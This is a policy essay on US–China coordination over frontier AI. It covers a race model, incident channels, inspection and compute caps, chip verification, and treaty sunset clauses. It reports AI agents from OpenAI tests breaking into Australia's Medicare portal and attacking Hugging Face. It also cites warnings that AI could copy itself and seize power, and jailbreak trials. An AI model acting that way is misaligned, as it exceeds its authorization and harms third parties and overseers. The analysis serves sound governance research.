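In June, an agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Australia can improve its own defences and take legal action afterwards, but it had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. The United States did, but it gets most of the profits from OpenAI and bore little of the harm. A government in that position will tend to regulate too lightly, even if its officials are competent and well-meaning.

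Development of the largest models would be hard to move abroad quickly, which weakens the worry that strict national limits would drive it there. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. A strict national limit would more likely affect where companies build their next data centres. But companies can rent computing power across borders. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Anyone can also modify a model with public weights almost anywhere.

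Fear of a rival is the hardest of the three to deal with, because it can stop two governments from restraining their developers even when both would be better off if they did.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or to restrain their developers. If both restrain, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 for taking the lead and the other gets 1. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 2. Each country that races also imposes a loss *d* on both, representing the added risk of a catastrophe. The table gives A's result first.

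| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1 − *d*, 4 − *d* |
| **A races** | 4 − *d*, 1 − *d* | 2 − 2*d*, 2 − 2*d* |

If B restrains, racing changes A's result from 3 to 4 − *d*. If B races, racing changes A's result from 1 − *d* to 2 − 2*d*. In both cases A gains 1 − *d* by racing. So if *d* is below 1, each country races whatever the other does. With *d* at 0.5, both end up with 1, when each would have had 3 if both had restrained. If *d* is above 1, restraint is in each country's own interest, so they don't need a treaty.

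The problem arises because a country that races bears only half of the 2*d* loss it causes. Compared with a race, a binding deal is worth 1 + 2*d* to each country, so its value rises as *d* approaches 1. Treaties are therefore most useful when the danger is serious but not great enough to make each government stop on its own.

The model assumes that both countries agree on *d*, which they may not. Suppose A puts it at 0.6 and B puts it at 1.4, and each knows the other's view. B will show restraint whatever A does. A expects 3.4 from racing alone and 3 from a deal, so it refuses to sign. By its own estimate, B gets −0.4 without a deal and 3 with one, so it could offer A something for signing, perhaps trade concessions, and still come out ahead. A government that admits it is frightened weakens its bargaining position, which is a reason not to take official statements about AI risk entirely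 at face value.

The model also leaves out doubt about compliance. A country that secretly breaks the deal gains 1 − *d*, so the deal holds only if the expected penalty exceeds that gain. With *d* at 0.6 and a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8. The chance of detection depends on how well compliance can be verified.

The countries in the model also choose only once. If they chose every year and could see each other's choices, the threat of a renewed race might be enough to deter defection. With *d* at 0.5, a country that defected would gain 0.5 in the first year and lose 2 in every year after. But the threat works only if the losing country can still respond, and some governments may fear that it could not.

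### Fear of what the winner would do

In the game, a country that falls behind still gets something. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if a government expected much worse. In that scenario, the United States would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it secure its preferred outcomes in every area of power indefinitely. Such an advantage may well be impossible, since the United States would have to be almost safe from nuclear retaliation. But a rival that believed the United States could gain one might attack first. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, and the paper does not settle the matter.

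They ask whether the United States could reduce the danger by credibly committing not to threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI made that easy. If both countries could make such a commitment, victory would be less valuable and defeat less frightening. Suppose a lone racer got 3.5 instead of 4, and the other country 1.5 instead of 1 (before subtracting *d*). Each country would then restrain itself once *d* exceeded 0.5, so a much smaller danger would be enough to stop the race.

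The hard part is getting others to believe the commitment. A government that breaks a public promise damages its reputation, but that damage is small compared with the gain of world dominance. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. Even a sincere president cannot guarantee that the next one will keep the promise. Patell and Guest therefore also discuss guarantees that would make an attack difficult or impossible, some of which depend on technology that does not exist yet.

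They conclude that reassuring rivals is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will get this power. It is more feasible if rivals doubt that the advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. Those doubts are reasonable at present, so modest gestures might help. Pointing out that private companies build American AI probably would not help, because Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

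American rhetoric is currently alarming to other countries. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", foreign governments can infer that any country that falls behind will lose out.

### A channel for incidents

The least demanding form of coordination is an agreement between countries to warn each other. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the United States calls the technology "super intelligence".

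Governments need very little evidence to justify such a channel, because it costs almost nothing and accidents have already happened. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether the US government was behind it. A quick, believable explanation could prevent a serious crisis.

However, a government can't explain an incident to another government until the developer's own monitoring has traced the cause. OpenAI took nine days to connect the July attack on Hugging Face to its own tests. Until then, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report.

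The agreement also leaves out most of what the channel needs to work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that in the middle of that month there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

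*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese account linked to the state broadcaster, makes more specific suggestions. China and the United States would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The last point matters because each government will be tempted to hide an incident that reveals a weakness or an unannounced capability.

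### Shared tests

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, the law professor Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

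Shared tests make sense once models in both countries are approaching the same dangerous capability, and leading models have clearly reached that point in hacking. Their main value is that they might bring the two governments' estimates of *d* closer together. If A's estimate rose from 0.6 to above 1, A would hold back even without a treaty. But the tests could also reassure B, and if its estimate fell from 1.4 to 0.6, it would start racing too.

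Testing for cyberattacks poses a particular problem because a government that shares its results shows a rival's intelligence service how well its models can hack, and perhaps where they are weak. The two countries could share only their test methods, which is safer but does less to settle a disagreement about how dangerous the models are. Even with a common test, each country would be free to ignore a bad result.

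### Common safeguards with inspection

Common safeguards would remove some of that freedom, but each government would need a way to check that the other was applying them. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes four institutions. He models two of them on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

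| Institution | What it would do | Early step |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation based on computing power | Assess large training runs in advance, audit data centres and control releases | Risk assessments before training |
| International AI Agency | Harmonise domestic rules, monitor compliance and share AI's benefits | Joint work by national AI safety institutes |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Let countries import advanced chips only if the agency has certified their rules | A registry that gives each chip a unique identity |
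| US-led allied partnership | Train frontier models in a joint public-private project with strict security | A pilot project |

The scheme depends on controlling access to the best chips, which a country can get only if it accepts the rules and the inspectors. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies can make these chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

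However, the offer will appeal to China only if it wants the chips. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, access to better chips might still persuade China to accept inspections. If they catch up, the Secure Chips Agreement will have no leverage over China, the country it most needs to include.

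Belfield argues that the allied partnership could be safer, more legitimate and less adversarial than projects run by big technology companies or single states, but agreements with adversaries come only in its final phase. Until then, China might see little difference between a joint project and a race against several countries at once. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 16 November about an American deal with nine countries on AI supply chains, the ministry's spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

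Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and he concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling otherwise. The July agents are an early reason to doubt that assumption, because much of their success came from computation after training. The institutions might also take decades to build, but that is no reason to delay the chip registry, which would be useful for several kinds of agreement.

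The case for inspection becomes strong when one careless developer anywhere could cause mass harm abroad and known safeguards would prevent it. If the safeguards don't work, inspectors can confirm that every developer has installed them, but that won't prevent the harm.

### A treaty that waits for a trigger

Governments that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous might still agree on what to do if it does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a treaty of this kind. The treaty would require rigorous oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

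Countries could make an if-then commitment, agreeing in advance on what they will do if a specified risk arises. Diplomats would negotiate the terms before an emergency, because a delay of months might matter once one began. The agreement could start with a loose limit and regular reviews, as the Montreal Protocol did.

The game suggests that a treaty should trigger a pause while racing still looks worthwhile, because once *d* is plainly above 1, each country would stop anyway. But that earlier point is also when the leading country has the strongest reason to dispute the test results. A government about to lose a strategic lead would feel far more pressure than Karnofsky did at Anthropic to find that a model had not crossed the threshold, so the country that built the model should not make that judgement.

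Governments could sign such a treaty with only a plausible danger and a test for it that they both accept. They are closest to having such a test for cyberattacks, because the results of simulated network takeovers are fairly easy to interpret. There is no comparable test for loss of control, so a treaty could start with cyberattacks and add other triggers as better tests appear.

### A cap on training computation

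The most restrictive proposals would take effect before any test shows that a model is dangerous. In *Taking Control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil call for a global cap on the computing power used to train any single model. They also propose an internationally governed consortium that would research advanced AI safely and could halt development in an emergency.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) gives a more detailed plan. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. People could keep using existing AI. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, so the cap would be one-twentieth of that.

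One reason to set the cap so low is that developers keep finding ways to achieve the same abilities with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. After three years, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, which is more than GPT-4 used. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research as well. A ban would keep the cap effective for longer, but it's the most troubling part of the plan because governments would have to police ideas and small experiments as well as large data centres.

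A cap this strict would be justified if there were good evidence that the next generations of models would be catastrophically dangerous even with the best available safeguards, and that tests could not identify the dangerous ones in time. The July attack is weaker evidence than that, because OpenAI later found in experiments that such behaviour was far rarer under ordinary product conditions.

Supporters of a cap can reply that evidence this strong might come only from the catastrophe itself. That is possible, and it is a good argument for preparing a cap before anyone knows whether it will be needed. It is a weaker argument for imposing one now, when a cap would do substantial harm to science and medicine and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the political will does not exist.

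### What international law can already do

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama.

Some duties under international law already apply. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges its members to prevent anyone in their territory from developing such weapons. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to have effective laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government would have difficulty defending itself under any of these rules if it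 knew that a model on its territory was giving terrorists effective help with a pathogen and did nothing.

The word "knowingly" limits the Corfu Channel rule. Australia would have a weak claim against the United States over the Medicare breach unless American officials knew, or should have known, that OpenAI's agents were likely to do such things. After so many published incidents, governments will find it harder to plead ignorance next time. An alert sent through an incident channel would make the sender's knowledge easier to prove, which could strengthen the law but also discourage governments from using the channel. A promise not to treat alerts as admissions of fault would make them less reluctant.

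Existing law is much less useful for slowing development. None of these rules limits a model's size or capability, and the United States does not accept the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so a country that wanted a pause would have to negotiate one.

### Where diplomacy stands

China's government has warned for some time that people might lose control of AI. An official AI safety framework from September 2024 raised the possibility that AI systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize power from humans. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Xi did not offer to limit Chinese models, so the statement required no concession from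 him. Still, it would be harder for him to make if China's leaders thought the United States had invented the danger.

Trump's position was less clear. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he also told NBC News that he and Xi thought guardrails were good, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

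The most specific result concerned military use of AI. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would go considerably further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent announced it in a television interview, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention it. The agreement would also restrict only how armies use AI, leaving both countries free to build more capable models.

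*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued after the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. For now, both governments act as if *d* were below 1, though their statements suggest it could rise to 1 or more.

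It is unclear whether the round of talks promised for November took place. The United States and China had a first exchange during trade negotiations in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they never held a second session. This time the two presidents have endorsed the talks, and the presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

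The United Nations offers a slower and much wider forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy, and the mandate excludes military AI. Neither body can bind a government. In September 2025 a senior American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international organisations.

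This process is unlikely to produce a cap on training, but the UN includes the countries that a deal between the United States and China would leave out. Australia, for example, has no frontier developer to restrain and nothing to trade for another country's restraint, yet an American company's AI agent has already broken into its health system.

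## Checking an international limit and deciding when to lift it

A channel for reporting incidents can work on trust, but no government will restrain its AI developers for long based only on a rival's promise. A limit on development therefore needs a way for each side to detect cheating by the other. It also needs a rule for when it ends, which researchers have studied much less.

### What inspectors could check

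Most proposals start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and inspectors can count them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' task into confirming that a country used its declared computing power as it said and confirming that it has no large undeclared supply. The methods that could start soonest rely mostly on people rather than new technology.

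| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What a rival learns | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Smuggled or missing chips | Chips sold before tracking began | How much computing power a country has, and where | Counting, yes; chips that report their own location, no |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared equipment | What the chips compute, and anything between visits | Layout and equipment | Yes |
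| Records of training runs | Runs above the limit, false declarations | Work on hidden chips | Code and data, unless inspectors use a facility both sides trust | Logs, yes; secure checks between rivals, no |
| Devices on cables and power supplies | Activity that doesn't match the records | Hidden sites | Little if the device is secure, a great deal if it is not | No |
| Examiners, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, banned research | Small, loyal teams | Possibly the company's best ideas | Yes, though rivals may not admit them |
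| Intelligence gathering | Large hidden sites, secret projects | Small or well-guarded sites | Whatever the agency can find | Yes |

Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) think inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A chip could also report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a signal, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can send replies from one place while the chip works in another.

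New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It has found the buildings for only 15%, though it looked only for large sites.

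### How small a secret project could be

The importance of a few missing chips depends on the limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to total each customer's computation:

**computation = peak speed × utilisation × running time × number of chips**

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 operations per run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run at the cap would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days, or about a month on 1,000 chips and three days on 10,000.

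Satellites can reliably detect only data centres larger than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of these chips, so they could not be used to enforce that cap. Even an inventory that covered 99.99% of the world's frontier chips would miss about 2,000, enough to complete such a run in two weeks.

A cap this low is easy to break, but breaking it does little harm as long as dangerous models need far more computation. If a dangerous model took 10^27 operations, 10,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to train it. Whoever hid them would also struggle to add more, because inspectors would be watching the factories that make new chips. The gap between the cap and the computation a dangerous model needs is a safety margin that gives inspectors time to find chips they missed.

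### Checking what known chips do

A country could also misuse chips that inspectors know about. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors test the register, and shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days, and a run at the cap needs 3.2% of them. The data centre would therefore have to account for about 97% of its chips' time, or 99.7% if it had 100,000 chips.

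Inspectors could test the register by re-running a sample of the work and comparing the results. No company wants to hand its code to a rival state, so the inspectors would need a facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a workable scheme that combines such a facility with narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. That hardware is at an early stage. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presented a schematic design for a device that would record the traffic in a cluster of chips for later checking.

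Records could also support a limit on the pace of research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, publish the share of their computing power that goes to improving capabilities, and let an outside auditor check the figure. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They think a determined company could cheat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

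If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, which would still be a large slowdown. The same error would be far too big for a cap of 10^24, because 6% of a 10,000-chip data centre's time over 90 days is enough for almost two runs of that size. A limit on the research share can therefore work with much less precise records than a low cap can. But it requires auditors to decide which research improves capabilities, and Dean and Larsen admit that this is hard to define crisply.

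### What people can reveal

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person on a hidden project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have about an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 people about 18%. As AI takes over more research, smaller teams can achieve more, so whistleblowing may become less effective as the danger grows.

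Evaluators embedded in a company could notice a new training method that someone counting chips would miss. But they would also learn the secrets that a rival most wants. The United States and China would each be reluctant to admit the other's experts, so the evaluators might have to come from a neutral country and report only whether the company complied.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without a country's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much cooperation they require, and those that need little or none would still work if a country expelled inspectors. However, a government that accuses another of cheating based on intelligence may have to choose between revealing its sources and asking other countries to take its word.

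Using several detection methods makes cheating less attractive. In the earlier model of a race, only a penalty above 0.8 would deter a country that gained 0.4 by cheating and had a 50% chance of being caught. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%, so a penalty above 0.46 would be enough. The methods are unlikely to be fully independent, since a government that can silence its engineers can probably also make them falsify records.

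### Is any of this good enough?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is more sceptical. He thinks verification makes enforcing limits on AI fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

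Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on training runs that need an enormous, visible data centre, but they could not yet enforce a low cap against a government set on deceiving them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites researchers who think the highest levels of auditing, which try to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

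Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to verification than technology. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that every extra assurance may expose something of strategic value. It considers a weaker bargain, in which both countries keep developing AI but accept limited monitoring so that neither is taken by surprise. Chip counts would suit that bargain because they reveal little about how a model works.

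Governments should start building these verification measures before they have a treaty. Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments can close quickly once they have the political will. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That work would be useful even if the two governments never agreed on a cap.

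### Why better algorithms erode a cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table is based on a cap of 10^24 operations and a dangerous model that would take 10^27 operations today.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Dangerous model fits under the cap after | Time 10,000 hidden chips would need if they started in two years |
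|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 23 years | Over 4 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 1 month |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | Less than a day |

The slowest rate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which found that algorithmic gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put the gains at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but they could be as little as 20-fold over the same period for training runs of only 10^16 operations. A cap of 10^24 operations is a hundred million times larger than such a run, so it would probably erode much faster than the first row suggests.

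The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of computation, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If progress comes in jumps like that, an average rate is a poor guide to when a cap will fail. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a wide range, with models gaining between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year on its capability scale for a fixed amount of training computation.

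A fixed cap therefore becomes looser every year, so governments would have to keep lowering it to hold the danger constant. Eventually they would be looking for clusters too small to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, and expect tracking new chips and monitoring known ones to remain feasible for longer.

Scher and colleagues also propose banning some research, which would slow the erosion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists ways to check such a ban, from testing models for unexplained gains in capability to reviewing research plans, monitoring employees' computers and giving people lie-detector tests. Most of these are far more intrusive than counting chips. A cap on computation alone is better suited to delaying AI by a few years than to holding it back indefinitely.

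### What would end the limit

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties. None of them gives criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. They mostly explain how a country can withdraw before then. Leaving out criteria for ending makes sense for nuclear weapons, which further research will not make safe, but the usual reason for limiting AI is to gain time until people can develop it safely.

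Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition, ranked from most to least important:

1. **Accuracy:** it reflects whether the risk has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. **Sovereignty:** it leaves a country a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
3. **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the parties have met it.
4. **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something like it successfully.

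The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect large economic gains from it. Fear makes them more willing to give up some sovereignty, and the expected gains make it more important to lift the limit at the right time. Finke argues that governments willing to negotiate such a treaty would probably share that fear. This is plausible for a strict cap, but a president who calls an AI takeover "a hoax" would put sovereignty first and might sign only a mild limit with an easy exit.

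Finke's ratings show that no condition does well on all four tests:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
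| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties choose later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Among the criteria for lifting the limit, only progress in safety and preparedness rates high for accuracy, but nobody knows how to write it into a treaty. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction with and without the limit, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent being overruled. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove that a system is safe or explain its output completely.

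Resistance to jailbreaks is easier to test, but a good result can mislead. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and no tester got harmful answers in every one of the ten test cases. In a later public challenge, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the first trial could have loosened the limit too soon.

A record without incidents is also weak evidence that lifting the limit would be safe, because it covers only the models that the limit allows. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

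Finke therefore recommends a limit of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The plan resembles the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to research on the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Unlike the ozone limits, the AI limit would apply from the start.

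### Is four months' notice right?

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. The treaty's members need to be free to respond before the data centre is finished. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed expansion of a frontier data centre took about four months. Finke uses the shorter time for the notice period. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, only about 28% had a shorter notice period.

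The calculation assumes that members detect the construction on the first day. If they detected it two months late and then gave four months' notice, they would be free to act six months after construction began. That is two months after a four-month project would be complete, but six months before a 12-month project would be.

The size of the limit matters even more. Finke assumes that the limit roughly equals what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Under the much lower cap of 10^24, an outsider could complete a run of the maximum size in a month with 1,000 chips in an existing building, so four months' notice would be too long.

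The remaining members also need time to respond to a withdrawal, which is a reason for longer notice. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so four months is more than half of that lead. A country could also prepare in secret before giving notice.

Scher and colleagues propose a 12-month withdrawal period, during which the departing country must help certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. That would make withdrawal much less dangerous, but a great power might never sign a treaty that gave it so little real freedom to leave.

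The better solution is to track chips well enough to detect an outsider's project early. Finke accepts that this would change the calculation, and it would let members agree to a longer notice period. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

### Permanent by accident, or over too soon

People who expect great benefits from AI may fear that a temporary limit will never end. A condition such as expert consensus might be impossible to meet, and anyone who gains from the limit has a reason to keep tightening the condition. People who are more afraid of AI worry that the limit will lapse on a date unrelated to the danger. The United States and Russia extended New START, their nuclear arms treaty, for five years only days before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

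Whether a limit survives can depend on the rule for what happens when governments disagree. Suppose two governments each have an independent 70% chance of wanting to continue. The limit has a 49% chance of surviving if extending it requires both votes, and a 91% chance if ending it requires both. Finke's plan requires agreement for an extension, so a country that wanted the limit gone could let it lapse by refusing every proposal.

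A cap on computation can also lose its effect without anyone voting to lift it. If the computation needed for a given ability fell 4-fold a year, a cap left unchanged for five years would end up allowing models with abilities that today take about 1,000 times the capped amount. Those would include the dangerous model in the earlier example.

Ending a limit too early is usually harder to correct than keeping it too long. Governments can lift an unnecessary limit whenever they agree to, but they cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Keeping a limit too long also does irreversible harm, because people die waiting for better medicine. On balance, this favours continuing the limit by default for a short, fixed time and then loosening it in small steps, unless the parties agree otherwise. Inspections should continue after the limit ends, so that governments can restore it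 quickly if they were wrong to lift it.

### Lessons for sunset clauses

Domestic lawmakers have an easier task than treaty negotiators. A company cannot withdraw from a law, so the law doesn't need a notice period for withdrawal, and a regulator can demand records that a foreign government would refuse to hand over. A country can also restore an expired law without a rival's consent. But renewal can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, especially when Congress and the president disagree, so an expiry date is risky for a rule that guards against a catastrophe.

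Expiry dates are better suited to orders against a single model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* places the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in a period when officials worked without published criteria or defined timelines. An order that expired after, say, 30 days unless the regulator published its reasons for renewing it would press officials to explain their decisions. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting of models but opposes giving the government a standing veto over releases, which automatic expiry would help prevent.

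Like a treaty's cap on compute, the compute threshold in a law such as California's needs a review that can lower it, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

Lawmakers who set a temporary limit on the whole industry should name the findings that would end it and schedule the review well before the expiry date. Otherwise, companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend its final months preparing to speed up as soon as it ends, which is what Finke fears under a treaty.
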